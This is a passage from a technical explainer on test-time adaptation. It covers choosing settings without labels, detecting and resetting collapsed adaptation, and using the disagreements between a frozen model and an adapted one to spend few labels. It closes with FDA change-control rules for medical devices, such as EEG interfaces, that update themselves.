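Its correction treats uneven predictions as a sign of failure, so a stream with unbalanced classes could cause false alarms. If a wheelchair user needs "left" nine times out of ten and the decoder predicts the commands correctly and with high confidence, the correction factor is 9.7. Even if dropout changes only 3 per cent of the predictions, the estimated error rate is 29 per cent.

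### Choosing settings without labels

The same problem affects the choice of learning rate, update rate and buffer length. Researchers often tune these with test labels that an operator wouldn't have. In their survey, Wang and colleagues name inconsistent tuning as one reason earlier studies disagree. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and colleagues, 2024) compares ways to choose the learning rate, the optimiser's momentum and some method-specific settings. The table shows the resulting accuracy in per cent.

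| Basis for choosing the settings | *Tent*, CIFAR-100-C | EATA, CIFAR-100-C | *Tent*, ImageNet-C | EATA, ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 53.6 | 53.6 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Lowest entropy on the target | 5.3 | 21.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Accuracy on source data after adapting | 59.9 | 61.8 | 28.0 | 28.9 |
| Accuracy on another dataset | 59.6 | 61.9 | 31.1 | 14.6 |
| 100 labelled target images | 59.2 | 62.0 | 30.3 | 32.3 |
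| All target labels | 60.2 | 62.4 | 31.4 | 36.0 |

Choosing the settings with the lowest entropy favours those that make entropy minimisation collapse. Choosing by source accuracy reliably excluded collapsed models but usually missed the best settings. Choosing with a hundred target labels mostly gave an accuracy within a point of the best. This was enough labels because bad settings lowered accuracy by tens of points, a difference visible even in a small sample.

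Chosen settings can also stop working when the stream gets longer. When Cygert and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100-C stream ten times, *Tent* reached an accuracy of 28.7 per cent with settings chosen on another dataset, compared with 60.4 per cent with the best settings.

They did not test buffer lengths or the update rates of running statistics. For these, an operator could choose the length whose average best predicts the next sample. If the noise is independent, the expected squared prediction error is

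$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x_{t+1}-\hat\mu_t)^2\right]=\sigma^2+\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat\mu_t-\mu_{t+1})^2\right].$$

The first term is the same for every buffer, so the buffer with the smallest prediction error also has the most accurate mean. Finding it requires no labels.

Comparing buffer sizes by their prediction error takes a lot of data. In the earlier example, with a drift of 0.01 standard deviations per sample, the best buffer holds 27 samples. Its expected squared prediction error is only 0.022 lower than that of a buffer of 14, out of a total of about 1.05. With one statistic, this difference would take roughly 1,300 trials to reach two standard errors. Pooling 20 independent statistics would reduce this to about 65 trials, which is feasible within a session.

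However, this criterion is a poor way to choose the buffer length when classes come in runs. The last few trials then predict the next one very well because they belong to the same class, so the criterion would lead to a short buffer, which does the most harm on such streams.

### Freezing, resetting and asking for labels

After an alarm, the operator can stop the updates, restore an earlier state or ask for labels. *Should This Case Be Adapted?* (2026) proposes a rule that automatically stops adaptation in models that divide images into regions. The rule is based on how fragmented the predicted regions are, and it does not need the repeated runs that dropout requires.

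Stopping updates leaves existing errors in the model. With exponential weights at a rate of 0.1, if an alarm is raised 25 trials after an electrode comes loose, faulty trials already carry 93 per cent of the reference's weight. The system would therefore have to restore a copy from before the fault. As a last resort, it can always return to the source statistics, but this leaves the original shift uncorrected.

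*The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) illustrates how hard it is to time alarms on data streams where the correct values arrive either immediately or after a delay. A detector raised an alarm in 43 of 45 disturbed runs and in 8 of 45 matched clean ones, with median detection delays of 405 and 501 steps in the two settings. Suspending updates protected the model from contaminated data but also stopped it from following real changes. The frozen model was a useful reference because adaptation sometimes made predictions much worse. On weather data with immediate feedback, the adapter's error was 2.9 to 22 times that of the frozen model.

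Lee and colleagues used their accuracy estimate to decide when to reset the model to its source state. They reset it when the last five estimates were lower than the five before them, or when estimated accuracy fell below a fixed limit. This raised accuracy by an average of 11.7 points across six adaptation methods, compared with 8.7 points from resetting at every actual change of corruption.

All of that average gain came from two failing methods, *Tent* and EATA, which improved by 37 and 49 points. Three methods that had been working lost 5 to 6 points each. A simpler rule, which resets when the model's average entropy gets too low, restored *Tent*'s performance but did not help EATA. Resets are therefore a good precaution for a method that might collapse, but they make a stable one perform worse.

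A few well-chosen labels can show whether adaptation helps. At an accuracy of about 70 per cent, 100 randomly chosen labels leave a standard error of 4.6 points, too large to detect a five-point loss. The operator can use fewer labels by running the frozen model in the background and labelling only the trials on which it and the adapted model disagree. With two classes, exactly one model is right on each of these trials. Suppose they disagree on 30 of 300 trials and the adapted model is right on 22 of the 30. Adaptation has then gained nearly five points, and if the models were equally accurate, a split this uneven would occur less than 2 per cent of the time. An EEG user could supply such labels by confirming or rejecting the command after a disagreement.

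In live use, the comparison slightly favours the adapted model, because the user reacts to its output and not to the frozen model's.

### Rules for medical devices that update themselves

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since the end of 2022, the law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's final December 2024 guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices recommends that a plan describe each modification, set out how the manufacturer will test and release it, and assess its benefits and risks. The plan should also specify whether updates happen automatically, and whether they are the same on every device or differ between sites or patients.

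A running reference updates automatically and differs for each user. The guidance calls for performance tests with acceptance criteria, but nobody can run a labelled test after every trial. A manufacturer would probably have to validate the update rule in advance on data from many users, including streams with faults and unbalanced classes, and set limits beyond which the device stops updating. It is less clear whether re-estimating a mean counts as a modification, because the manufacturer fixes the rule and only the mean changes. Entropy minimisation would be harder to fit into such a plan, since it can change the weights in many more ways than a manufacturer could test beforehand.
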